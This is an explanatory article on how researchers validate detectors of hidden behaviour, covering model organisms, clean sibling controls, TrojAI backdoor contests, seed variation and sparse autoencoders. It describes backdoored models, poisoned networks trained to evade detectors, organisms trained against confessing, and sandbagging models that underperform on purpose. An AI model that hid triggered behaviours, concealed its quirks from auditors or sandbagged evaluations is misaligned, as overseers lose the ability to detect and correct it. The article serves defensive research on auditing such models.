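# Held-out model organisms and clean sibling models as controls in interpretability research

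## What a held-out model and a clean sibling each test

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Its output depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers adjusted during training and fixed from one prompt to the next, and on its activations, which are numbers the network computes anew for each word it processes. Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples until it has some new skill, style or habit.

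Interpretability research tries to work out from a model's internals what the model does and why. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, count a network as understood when people can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a concept off the model's activations. Steering adds a vector to the activations while the model is writing, to see how the output changes. An activation oracle is a second language model trained to answer questions in plain language about the first model's activations. These are all white-box methods, which need access to the model's internals, whereas black-box methods use only prompts and replies. Each of these methods produces a hypothesis, and Sharkey and colleagues criticise the field for too often treating hypotheses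 as conclusions. They also warn that a probe detects a correlation and can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the model's output.

To check a hypothesis about a model's hidden behaviour, researchers need to know already what that behaviour is. They rarely know this for ordinary models, so they train a known behaviour into an existing model and see whether a method can find it. The trained model is called a model organism. The term comes from biology, where, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026), it spread with the genome projects of the 1990s and gained formal recognition in 2000, when the US National Institutes of Health designated a list that included the mouse, the fruit fly and the zebrafish. A biologist's fruit fly stands in for other species, whereas a model organism in AI research is more like a strain of mouse bred to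 develop one particular disease.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) describes an implanted behaviour, or quirk, as a trigger plus a reaction. For example, one of the paper's organisms brings up submarines whenever the conversation turns to military matters. The quirk expression rate is the share of responses to triggering prompts that contain the reaction. An organism's ancestor is the saved copy of the model from which its training started.

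### What a good score can mean

When a method finds the implanted behaviour in every organism on which its developers built and tuned it, its score may depend on the behaviour, a training trace, or both. A training trace is a change that training leaves in the model whether or not the behaviour is active. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning leaves a mark in the activations that stands out against the differences between training seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, show a much cruder trace in an organism that answers ordinary chat questions by repeating itself. A method could distinguish that model from its ancestor without detecting its quirk.

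The score may also depend on a model-specific cue, a feature that identifies which model or training run is being examined. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and all play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4. A tool that only recognised PRISM-4 would pick out all 56, though nothing suggests that any tool tested on them relies on this cue.

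In the development models, the behaviour, the trace and the cue always occur together, so no amount of success on those models can show which of the three a method detects.

### The two controls

A held-out organism, one that played no part in designing, tuning or selecting the method, tests whether the method transfers. If the method finds the organism's behaviour too, its earlier success did not rest on something peculiar to the development models.

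A clean sibling is trained from the same ancestor in a comparable way, but without the implanted behaviour, so a tool should raise no alarm on it. The sibling is a negative control and must meet the same requirements as any other. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), an analysis of how generative AI produces false positives in science, asks for a control that matches everything except the target and goes through the whole analysis, including the selection rules. For a clean sibling, this means the same training objective, a similar quantity and mixture of data, and the same tool, prompts and judge. If an investigator tries a tool at forty settings on the organism and reports the best result, they should try forty settings on the sibling as well.

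*CANARY* (2026), which presents a detector for harmful fine-tuning data, includes a compact version of this control. It fine-tuned versions of one model at matched rates on harmful medical advice, a harmless legal persona or sequences of random tokens. It measured the detector's AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance. On the persona and random-token versions, the AUROC stayed at about 0.5 at every rate tested. A detector that responded to fine-tuning in general should have scored above chance on those versions.

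Some negative controls take less work to make. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes comparing any interpretability finding with what the same method yields on null models, such as networks with randomised weights. Some methods fail this test. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), scores that grade machine-written descriptions of a network's internal features were much the same for a small trained language model and for randomised versions of it. Passing the test is only weak evidence that a behaviour detector works, however, because a randomised network lacks everything the model has learned, and a detector could tell the two apart by almost any of it. The ancestor is much closer to the organism, but it still lacks both the behaviour and the fine-tuning.

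### An invented example

Suppose a team builds a detector that reads a model's activations and reports either "hidden behaviour" or "nothing found". The team fine-tunes ten model organisms from one ancestor, each with its own quirk, and the detector flags all ten. It also correctly reports "nothing found" for the ancestor.

A colleague now fine-tunes ten clean siblings from the same ancestor, with the same number of training steps and the same proportion of general chat mixed in. The siblings are trained on ordinary conversations instead of the quirk demonstrations used for the organisms. The detector flags eight of the ten siblings.

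The detector was detecting fine-tuning. Comparison with the ancestor could not have revealed this, because the ancestor was the only model in the first experiment that had not been fine-tuned. The gap between ten out of ten and eight out of ten is weak evidence that the behaviour contributes anything. If the detector did not respond to behaviour and flagged 18 of the 20 models at random, both unflagged models would be siblings in 45 of 190 equally likely cases, or about 24% of the time.

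Held-out organisms would not have helped either. Ten more organisms with new quirks would have carried the same trace of fine-tuning, so the detector would most likely have flagged them all, and the team would have reported excellent transfer.

A second invented detector could fail in the opposite way. It contains, in effect, a list of the ten development quirks, and it flags any model that shows signs of one of them, such as submarines. It flags all ten organisms and clears all ten siblings. Only a test on an organism with an eleventh quirk would show that the detector cannot find anything its developers had not already thought of.

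### Why neither control replaces the other

A published method shows the same division. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter, a small set of add-on weights, across several hundred organisms descended from one model. When attached to a fine-tuned model, the adapter makes the model describe its own learned behaviour. They then tried it on the AuditBench organisms, which were not used to train it. An AI agent using the adapter identified the hidden behaviour 59% of the time, against 53% with the next-best tool, which is respectable evidence that the adapter transfers to new organisms.

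Yet Shenoy and colleagues also report a high rate of false positives. The adapter tends to describe behaviours from its training set even when the model it is applied to lacks them, especially when that model is the base model. The 59% figure could not have shown this, because every AuditBench model has an implanted behaviour and only one of the agent's ten guesses needs to be right. In a separate test on seven implanted behaviours, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, found that the adapter detected some and consistently reported wrong behaviours in place of the others.

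Organisms can, up to a point, serve as negative controls for one another in place of trained siblings. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, score the same 518 groups of prompts on every suspect model, so a group related to one model's trigger should not stand out on the others. They also vary the base models and training methods to rule out an artefact of any single pipeline. Shenoy and colleagues use a similar comparison for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on tests. The adapter reported sandbagging in 33.0% of responses from two sandbagging models and in 15.8% from AuditBench models that do not sandbag. Such comparisons help identify which behaviour a model has, but they cannot test whether it has one at all, because every organism in the set does.

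Failures on either control also need careful interpretation. A method may miss a held-out organism because the organism barely shows its behaviour, which is one reason to measure the quirk expression rate first. Wang and colleagues also ask for a check that the reaction disappears when the trigger is removed from the prompt, since a model may have learned to produce the reaction everywhere. This check compares two prompts on one set of weights, so it tests whether the organism is sound, not whether a detector responds to fine-tuning. An alarm on a clean sibling may be correct. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the quirks their base model already had, and any sibling of their organisms would start from the same base. "Clean" means only that the sibling lacks the implanted behaviour; it may have others, such as the harmless legal persona in *CANARY*.

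### Prompts, behaviours, training runs and training methods

"Held out" is an incomplete description unless it specifies what the developers held out. In the weakest version, they hold out only prompts, and test the method with new questions on the same model they used to develop it. This guards against dependence on particular wordings, but the weights are unchanged, so any trace or cue they carry is still there.

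Holding out behaviours means testing on a model organism with a new quirk, made by the same process as the earlier ones. This would expose the detector with the list of ten, but not the one that responds to fine-tuning, since the new organism went through the same kind of fine-tuning.

Holding out training runs means training the same quirk with the same recipe but a different seed or data order. Sharkey and colleagues list multiple instances with different random seeds as one property of an ideal model organism. Szablewski and colleagues used three orderings of the data to train their cake-baking organisms, which are trained to treat a set of false facts about cakes as true. The interpretability scores changed little for almost all of these organisms.

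Holding out training methods is the most demanding of the four. The test organism then acquires its behaviour through a different objective, kind of data or data mixture. Szablewski and colleagues warn against generalising from organisms that share the same training recipe.

Results can differ greatly between these versions. Using adapters for a 14-billion-parameter model, Shenoy and colleagues measured how often a fine-tuned model correctly described its own behaviour. The rate reached 64.4% on held-out behaviours from the categories used in training, but on AuditBench it reached only 10.0% and then levelled off. Both figures come from held-out organisms, so readers can't tell from the term "held-out models" alone how far the test models differ from the training ones. The AuditBench models have different behaviours, acquired them differently, and were also trained against confessing, so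 the gap can't be attributed to any single factor.

AuditBench's held-out set mixes these categories. AuditBench tuned its tools on 12 of its 56 models, which covered six of the 14 behaviours, both ways of implanting them, and one of the two ways of training against confession. Of the other 44 models, 32 have a behaviour that was not used in tuning, and 12 combine a familiar behaviour with the unfamiliar anti-confession training. Only 16 of the 44 have both a new behaviour and the new anti-confession training, and those 16 are the relevant ones for anyone who expects to meet a new behaviour in a model made in a new way.

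Clean models can lose their independence too. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (2026) describes a detector that learns how much harmless fine-tuning normally changes a model, then flags changes outside that range. This sensibly builds the comparison with clean siblings into the method. But the clean models used to set the range have become development models, so an unbiased estimate of the false-alarm rate requires other clean models.

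### Counting models rather than prompts

Ten organisms with a hundred prompts each give a thousand scored responses. It is tempting to treat these as a thousand observations. They are not, because responses from one model resemble one another: if a trace in the weights sets off the detector on the first prompt, it will probably do so on the second. The quantity that matters is the within-model correlation, written ρ, which runs from 0 (responses from one model are no more alike than responses from different models) to 1 (every response from a model gives the same verdict). With k models and m prompts each, the effective sample size is

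k × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

With ten models, a hundred prompts each and a correlation of 0.5 between responses from the same model, the effective sample size is 1000 / (1 + 99 × 0.5), or about 20. If the detector is right on 80% of responses, the 95% margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way, compared with about 2.5 points if all thousand responses were independent.

The unit of evidence for a claim about models is the model, so more prompts will not fix this. As m grows, the effective sample size approaches k / ρ, which is 20 here, so a thousand prompts per model would add almost nothing. Ten more models would double that limit. The correlation of 0.5 is assumed for this example, and a real study should estimate it from its own data.

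A small number of clean siblings also gives only a loose bound on a detector's false-alarm rate. Suppose a detector raises no alarms on ten clean siblings. If its true false-alarm rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^10, which falls to 5% when p is about 26%. So at 95% confidence, the detector could still flag one clean model in four. (This is the one-sided bound; the usual two-sided interval reaches 31%.) Getting the bound below 10% takes 29 siblings without an alarm, below 5% takes 59, and below 1% takes 299. These numbers assume that the siblings are independent draws from the population of interest. If they all share one ancestor and one recipe, the result supports a claim only about that ancestor and recipe.

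*LoRA as Oracle* (2026) uses more clean models than most evaluations do. It tests a detector for backdoors (behaviours hidden behind a secret trigger) in image classifiers. The detector raised false alarms on 12 of 48 clean models, a rate of 25%, with a 95% interval of roughly 15% to 39% if the models count as independent.

How much a false-alarm rate matters depends on how common the behaviour is. If 5% of a thousand models have a hidden behaviour, a detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest will flag 45 of the 50 models with the behaviour and 95 of the 950 without it. About a third of the 140 flags are correct. A detector that flags none of ten clean siblings could still have a false-alarm rate of 26%. At that rate there would be 247 false flags, and about 15% of all flags would be correct.

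Test sets usually contain a far larger share of positives than the world is likely to, which makes a detector's flags look more reliable than they would be in use. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) tests a method for detecting whether a model's developer has trained on private documents without permission. It uses 100 separately trained models per dataset, half of them compliant, and gives each model one score. On one dataset the detector caught 67% of the violators at a false-alarm rate of 10%, and 87% of its flags were correct. The paper states that the 87% assumes an even split between violators and compliant developers. If one developer in twenty were a violator, about 26% of the flags would be correct at the same error rates.

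## Backdoor detection contests with hidden clean models

A backdoor, or trojan, is a behaviour that an attacker trains a model to show when an input contains a trigger, a feature the attacker can add at will. For example, a traffic sign classifier might identify signs correctly but report a different sign when someone adds a small red polygon. Tests on ordinary photographs would not reveal the backdoor.

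People who download a model from a stranger want to know whether it has a backdoor, and presumably most such models have none. A detector is useful to them only if it recognizes the clean ones as clean, so backdoor researchers had good reason to test on both kinds. This was also practical, because an image classifier takes hours to train and a team can make hundreds with a backdoor and hundreds without.

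The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran contests of this kind through a programme called TrojAI, which began work in 2020. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) count 19,264 models made for the contests, about half of them poisoned. AuditBench, by comparison, has 56 models.

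### How TrojAI made and hid its models

In the early image rounds, the evaluators made each image by pasting a traffic sign onto a street photograph. To poison a model, they added a trigger to some of the training images and changed those images' labels. The triggers became more difficult over time. Some were polygons that worked only on one class of sign, in one position or in one colour. Others were filters that tinted the whole image, which made them harder to find for detectors that searched for a compact patch. The evaluators also put triggers on signs that were not supposed to activate the backdoor and left those labels correct, so that the model would learn the exact rule instead of reacting to any polygon.

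Clean models also caused difficulties, because a classifier that confuses two signs looks much like one with a backdoor. Reese and colleagues describe false positives as a major problem throughout the programme, and many turned out to be ordinary misclassifications. The evaluators responded by training all their models to be as accurate as possible and reasonably robust to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool an unpoisoned model.

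The organizers also discarded some models. According to *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, NIST's catalogue entry for the unreleased models, some were spares and others fell short on accuracy or on attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor works. Screening for attack success is the same sensible precaution as measuring a quirk's expression rate. But a clean model has no backdoor to test, so the clean and poisoned models were selected slightly differently and are not quite matched controls.

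The organisers divided each round's models into three sets. They published the training set with its labels and kept the test set hidden on a server at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Teams could submit a detector to the server about every twelve hours, as a sealed software package, and receive a score. The package ran without internet access. The organisers used a third set, the holdout set, which was also hidden, to check whether teams had gradually tuned their detectors to the test scores. The June 2020 round had 1,000 training models, 100 test models and 100 holdout models. In later rounds the organisers released far fewer training models, in some cases one clean and one poisoned, to push teams towards detectors that did not need many models to learn from.

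A detector had to give the probability that a model was poisoned. The programme first scored these probabilities by cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer, so lower scores were better. Always answering 0.5 scores 0.69 per model, and the early rounds set a target of half that. Assigning the correct answer a probability of only 1% scores 4.6, so teams learned to clip their answers away from 0 and 1. The programme later switched to AUROC, which measures how well a detector ranks poisoned models above clean ones and ignores calibration. AUROC was a fairer way to score detectors but less informative for a buyer, because it does not fix a threshold and so does not determine how many clean models a detector would flag.

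### From one round to the next

The hidden sets worked as intended within a round. NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) announced that several teams had met the target on both the test and holdout sets, and concluded that they had not overfitted the test set. Reese and colleagues likewise found that no team they examined in round 4 did much better on the test set than on the holdout set. One team submitted three detectors in a row that did very well on the training models but poorly on both hidden sets.

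However, all three sets came from the same generator. To test detectors on models from different generators, the evaluators took detectors from rounds 2, 3 and 4, which were image classification rounds held between August 2020 and February 2021, and ran each on the models from the other two rounds. The results were much worse. The ARM-UCSD team's round 3 detectors did well on round 3 but poorly on rounds 2 and 4. Another team's round 4 detectors did well on round 4 but not on the earlier rounds. Perspecta-PurdueRutgers's detectors did generalize better in later rounds, and some from round 4 also did well on round 2 and tolerably on round 3. A good holdout score was therefore evidence of how a detector would perform on new models from the same generator, but only weak evidence of how it would perform on other models.

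Changing the task or the architecture could matter as much. One group summarised each model's weights with simple statistics, such as means, norms and singular values, and trained a classifier on those summaries. Its AUROC was 0.99 in two rounds of malware detectors and 0.72 in a third. A different method, a linear classifier on the weights themselves, reached 0.96 on the object detection models of August 2022. On the object detection models of February 2023, which had three architectures instead of two, it scored 0.52, close to chance. The best rival method scored 0.93 on that round, so the linear classifier was missing detectable backdoors.

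### Detectors that depended on how the models were made

The linear classifier is also the clearest documented case of a detector relying on how the models were made. It treats a model's weights as one long list of numbers and learns a weighted sum that separates clean lists from poisoned ones. This works only if the number at a given position plays roughly the same role in every model, as it does when all the models start from one pre-trained network. If each model starts from its own random weights, equivalent units end up in different places, and comparing the lists position by position makes little sense.

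Reese and colleagues report both situations. On TrojAI's image-classification models of September 2022, the classifier scored between 0.96 and 1.0, depending on the architecture. On four sets of models trained from random weights, it scored 0.54 on handwritten digits, 0.44 on traffic signs, 0.71 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and 1.0 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Random starting weights therefore did not always lead to poor scores. Sorting the weights by size before comparing them removes the dependence on position, and it raised the three poor scores to 0.87, 0.90 and 1.0. It also lowered the scores on two of the three September 2022 architectures to about 0.8, because the positions of their weights had carried useful information.

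The classifier did separate backdoored models from clean ones, but its high scores held only for models with a common origin. The programme's evaluators knew about this problem and trained models from scratch whenever they could, because fine-tuning many models from one source made detection significantly easier. A detector could then directly examine how each model had changed from the source.

An early language-model round had a cruder regularity. The evaluators had fine-tuned models on fixed trigger phrases such as "mercury laboratory thermometer", and a poisoned model given "mercury" would supply the other two words. This made the backdoors very easy to find, more because of repetition in the fine-tuning data than because of the behaviour, so the evaluators changed their method.

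For round 4, Reese and colleagues also fitted a decision tree to the successes and failures of each of 14 good detectors to estimate which properties of a model changed a detector's accuracy. Architecture shifted accuracy by only about half a percentage point on average, while the number of training epochs shifted it by four to five points. The probability of simulated rain in the training images shifted it by almost four points, even though rain has nothing to do with backdoors. However, the rain settings were badly unbalanced across the models, and Reese and colleagues warn against reading much into the rain result.

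### Poisoned models built to pass as clean

In TrojAI, the evaluators made the poisoned models and the competitors tried to find them. The Trojan Detection Challenge, held in 2022 for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, also let competitors act as attackers by submitting poisoned networks in its evasive track. According to the rules on CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge* page, the organisers ran several detectors on these networks and on a held-out set of clean ones, and the submission hardest to tell apart from the clean set won. Mazeika (2023) reports that the organisers then used the winning method for the final round, in which teams had to detect the evasive backdoors.

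Training poisoned networks to resemble clean ones tests a detector more strictly than adding more clean models does. If the detector succeeds because the poisoned networks were carelessly made, such training can remove that advantage. The detector then has to find whatever the attacker could not hide without losing the backdoor.

### The 48 clean models of *LoRA as Oracle*

*LoRA as Oracle* applies the clean-model test to a recent detector that examines one image classifier at a time and needs no population of labelled models. For each class, the detector trains a small adapter that pushes the frozen model towards that class, then measures the size of the adapter's change relative to the existing weights and its alignment with them. A backdoored model has already learned a shortcut to its target class, so that class should need an unusually small and well-aligned change. The detector scores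 each class by its alignment minus its size, both measured against the median class, so the model's other classes act as the controls.

The detector makes this measurement twice, once with real clean images and once with images synthesised from the model. When both measurements give the same class, it reports that class as the target, and a repair step tries to erase the shortcut. On 89 poisoned models, the two measurements matched 70% of the time, and the shared class was nearly always correct.

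For the clean test, the researchers trained 48 models without a backdoor, with three seeds for each combination of four datasets and four architectures. The detector abstained on 36 and raised the 12 false alarms mentioned earlier. Ten of these came from the 24 models with ten classes (42%), and two came from the 24 models with many classes (8%). The overall false-alarm rate of 25% therefore depends on the mix of models, and someone auditing a ten-class model should expect a considerably higher rate.

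*LoRA as Oracle* attributes the alarms to overlap between two independent lists of candidate classes, which becomes rarer as the number of classes grows. This explanation is plausible if the lists are short. Two random pairs drawn from ten classes share a member 38% of the time, and two drawn from a hundred classes share one 4% of the time. If each version named only one class, however, they would agree by chance only 10% of the time with ten classes, and a rate of 42% would mean that both versions tend to name the same class in a clean model.

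In the experiments on poisoned models, the pipeline continued when the two versions disagreed and erased a shortlist of about two classes. In the clean test, disagreement appears to count as declining to act. An auditor does not know whether a model is poisoned and has to choose one rule for both cases, and the 75% abstention rate applies only if the rule is to stop when the versions disagree. That rule would leave many faint backdoors unrepaired. With 1% of the training data poisoned, the two versions agreed on 46% of CIFAR-10 models, hardly more than the alarm rate on clean ten-class models, and they were right less than half the time when they agreed.

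After a false alarm, the pipeline "repairs" a healthy model. Across the 12 cases, this lowered accuracy by 2.7 percentage points on average and by 4.7 at worst. The repair rejects any version of the model that loses more than five points, which limits the worst case. Averaged over all 48 models, the loss is about 0.7 points. Two older repair methods, NAD and I-BAU, lowered the accuracy of clean CIFAR-10 models by 20 to 31 points on average when applied unconditionally. This comparison somewhat favors the newer method, because the older ones had no option to leave a model unrepaired, and the paper's implementation notes do not list them among the methods that use the five-point limit.

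Results on clean models also led the researchers to keep reading only a single layer of the network by default. Reading a second layer raised correct identification of the target class on poisoned models from 86.7% to 90.9%, but it also raised the rate of confident false alarms on held-out clean models from zero to about two-thirds. (The zero is inconsistent with 12 alarms among 48 clean models, so this comparison probably used a different set.)

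Their hardest case was Narcissus, an attack that leaves every poisoned training image with its correct label, so the model never learns an obvious shortcut from one class to another. On ordinary backdoors, three of the detectors ranked the target class first about 80% of the time or more. On four Narcissus models, each with a different architecture, two of those detectors ranked the target class first for only one model each, and the third did so for none. The researchers also tried scoring classes by how unusual their alignment was in either direction. The real target classes lay between 0.8 and 1.4 robust standard deviations from the median, but the most extreme class in a clean model lay 2.08 away purely by chance. Without the clean model, a deviation of 1.4 might have been mistaken for a faint signal.

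### Triggers, target classes and diffuse behaviours

Backdoors pair a trigger with a reaction, as the quirks of language-model organisms do, and in both fields a "clean" model can still have unplanned behaviours. Reese and colleagues found that unpoisoned models can learn exploitable shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, which they call natural trojans.

But an image backdoor usually makes the model choose one particular class from a fixed list, and detectors rely heavily on that list. Some look for a class that stands out from the others, as *LoRA as Oracle* does. Others use trigger inversion, which alters an image step by step until the model's answer changes, then checks whether the alteration is suspiciously small. Trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in the TrojAI contests, especially as the models grew. The submarine quirk has no target class, and its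 trigger is a subject that people can raise in countless ways. Without other classes to serve as controls, researchers have to rely more on clean siblings.

TrojAI's text rounds fall in between. The early rounds used classifiers, such as models that judge whether a review is positive, and the trigger was a word or short phrase. In later language models, the trigger phrase made the model answer a question correctly and then drift into an advertisement for a fictional product. The models also generated advertisements that were not in their training data. This behavior was about as open-ended as a quirk, although the trigger was still an exact phrase. Reese and colleagues consider the traditional detection methods obsolete for triggers that consist of abstract concepts or the context of a conversation.

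TrojAI's rounds also had far fewer models after the programme moved to language models. The April 2024 round had 12 training models and 12 test models. If half the test models were clean, a detector that correctly cleared all six could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 39%, at 95% confidence. Every language-model round used fine-tuned copies of existing models, because training from scratch was too expensive. Researchers also make most language-model organisms by fine-tuning existing models, so methods that read the weights have the same advantage that TrojAI's evaluators had tried to remove by starting each model from fresh random weights.

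## Repeating interpretability findings on other training seeds

TrojAI's linear classifier relied on the positions of weights and often failed on models with separate random starts. An explanation of how a network works can fail for the same reason. Each layer of a language model has several attention heads, which are components that bring in information from earlier words, weighting some more than others. A researcher might correctly report that the second head in layer 3 gives most of its weight to the previous word, but the same claim may be false for a model that differs only in its training seed.

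*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes an artifact, which is one saved set of weights, from the procedure that produced it, which consists of the architecture, the training data, the method of choosing initial weights and the training objective. The same procedure run with a different random seed would have produced a different artifact. Thousands of papers had reported on BERT, an early Google language model, and many of their experiments used a single saved copy.

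### Three different seeds

The pretraining seed fixes the network's initial weights and usually the order of the pretraining text. The fine-tuning seed fixes the order of the fine-tuning examples and the starting values of any weights added at that stage. Interpretability tools often have seeds too, because many are small networks trained on the large network's activations, and others draw random samples for comparison.

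Model organisms descended from one ancestor share a pretraining seed with each other and with their clean siblings. Changing the fine-tuning seed leaves this shared pretraining in place, which may partly explain why reshuffling the fine-tuning data barely changed the scores of the cake-baking organisms. Fine-tuning seeds can have a larger effect, though. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) cites work on BERT in which initial weights and data order both contributed to differences between fine-tuned models. It also cites evidence that language models can retain fingerprints of their training seed, so the seed could serve as a model-specific cue.

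### How much behaviour changes with the pretraining seed

Sellam and colleagues trained BERT 25 times, varying the initial weights and the order of the data. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's TPU chips. On most tasks the original BERT scored within the range of the 25 new models. It beat all of them at recognising duplicate questions but did worse at reading comprehension, although small differences in the training setup may explain part of this.

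They also proposed a statistical procedure, the Multi-Bootstrap, for drawing conclusions from such a set. It repeatedly samples both the seeds and the test examples at random, with replacement, and recomputes the average score each time. The spread of these averages shows how uncertain the result is, given the variation in both seeds and test examples. When researchers apply a change to every pretrained model, the procedure compares each changed model with its unchanged counterpart. An organism and a clean sibling from the same ancestor form a similar pair, so a study with several ancestors could use the same statistics.

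*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) released the largest public collection of repeated training runs for models that write text. It added nine runs to the existing one for each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of openly documented language models, for a total of 50 runs. The sizes range from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and each run has 154 saved checkpoints. Every new run changed both the initial weights and the composition of the training batches, so the collection cannot be used to separate their effects.

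Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar across seeds, but models trained from different seeds often gave different answers to the same question. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical answers. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 early in training and then settled at about 0.5. If two models each chose among four answers equally often, a kappa of 0.5 would mean they gave the same answer to 62.5% of the questions.

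Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters were outliers in accuracy, and both had sudden spikes in training loss. A researcher with only one run of that size could not have told whether it was an outlier.

The researchers also trained probes for seven linguistic properties, such as parts of speech, and found similar results across seeds. Because they trained separate probes for each model, the results are evidence that every seed encodes this information, but not that a probe trained on one model would work on another.

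### Matching neurons

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for individual neurons that recur across five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds. They recorded every neuron's activations on 100 million tokens (words or word fragments). For each neuron in the first model, they then found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four.

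With tens of thousands of candidates, some neuron will correlate with almost anything. As a baseline, Gurnee and colleagues mixed the other model's neurons together at random and searched again among the mixtures. Their measure was the difference:

excess correlation = average over the other models of (best match among real neurons − best match among random mixtures)

In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons, about 1.3%, had an excess correlation above 0.5. The share was 1.26% in a Pythia model and 4.16% in the small GPT-2. The researchers acknowledge that the 0.5 threshold is arbitrary, but the neurons above it tended to match well in all four other models and usually had clear interpretations. One responded when the previous token contained a comma, and another responded to medical text.

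A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), reports that universal neurons, those that recur across seeds, appear early in training and mostly persist. Setting their outputs to zero changed the model's predictions far more than zeroing other neurons did, so they seem to matter. But a neuron picked at random has only a small chance of having a close counterpart in another seed. The chance is presumably higher for the neurons that researchers choose to write about, since universal neurons tend to be interpretable, but most interpretable neurons may still not be universal.

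### Trott's five axes

A component in one model may have a counterpart in another model even if the two aren't identical. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) proposes five axes along which a claim about a mechanism might carry over from one model to another. Two models correspond in function if they have components that do the same job, wherever those components are. They correspond in development if the components appear at the same point in training, and in position if the components are in the same layer or at the same relative depth. The relational axis is about how the components interact with the rest of the network, for instance whether one type of head is always in the layer after another type. The configurational axis is about geometry, such as whether the components occupy a particular region of the space of possible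 weights.

A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out a task. In Trott's view, two circuits probably need to match only in function to count as implementing the same function. A head's number within its layer can't be a criterion, because the order of heads in a layer is arbitrary in a standard network.

He tested development and position on 1-back heads, which direct attention from each token to the one just before it. This is about as simple as a mechanism gets, and it is plainly useful for predicting text, so it ought to recur if anything does. Trott used nine seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with 16 checkpoints per model, and ran them on ten English stories of about a thousand words each. For a sentence of n tokens, a head's score was

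R = (1 / (n − 1)) × the sum, for i from 2 to n, of the attention from token i to token i − 1

so a head with a score of 0.8 gives 80% of its attention to the previous token on average.

Strong 1-back attention appeared at about the same point in training for every model size, after roughly a thousand steps, or about two billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the models accounted for 95% of the variance. The trajectories of two models of the same size trained from different seeds correlated at 0.99 on average, and those of models of different sizes at 0.95. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and reached higher peaks.

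These correlations are less impressive than they look. Each trajectory records the highest score of any head in the model at each checkpoint, and two curves that stay low and then rise sharply will correlate strongly even if their details differ. The rise also came at nearly the same step in all the models, which is better evidence.

In the 14-million-parameter models, the heads usually formed in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Across model sizes, there was some sign of a peak in the middle layers, but little consistency. The results on layer position also changed when Trott measured a head's attention to the previous token relative to its attention to the current one, but the developmental results did not.

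Trott measured where the heads direct attention but, as he acknowledges, did not test how removing them affects the model's predictions. Findings can also recur only partly across seeds. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found the same large-scale internal organisation in four seeds of a small language model, along with differences it does not explain.

### Sparse autoencoders and the seed of the tool

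So far the network has changed and the method has stayed fixed. The opposite experiment keeps one network and trains the interpretability tool again.

Single neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-describes the activations in terms of a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a long list of numbers f, and its decoder uses that list to build an approximation of x. In the common TopK version, the network keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero:

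f = TopK(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

approximation of x = W_dec f + b_dec

Training adjusts the weights W and offsets b to make the approximation close. Each entry in the list is a feature, and the corresponding column of W_dec is its direction in activation space. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts on which it is active.

The same features may appear in a different order in two runs, so researchers have to match them before comparing the runs. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They matched the encoders and the decoders separately, and counted a feature as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner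 with a similarity of at least 0.7.

Two autoencoders trained on the same layer of a Pythia model with 160 million parameters shared 42% of their features. Each had about 32,000 features, and both received the same data in the same order, so only their initial weights differed. For autoencoders with 131,000 features each, trained on the much larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Even with nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in an average one appeared in none of the other eight.

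Many of these orphans looked like good features. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. The feature matched to it in the other run was active on characters inside longer words. A sensible label therefore doesn't show that a feature would appear again in another run.

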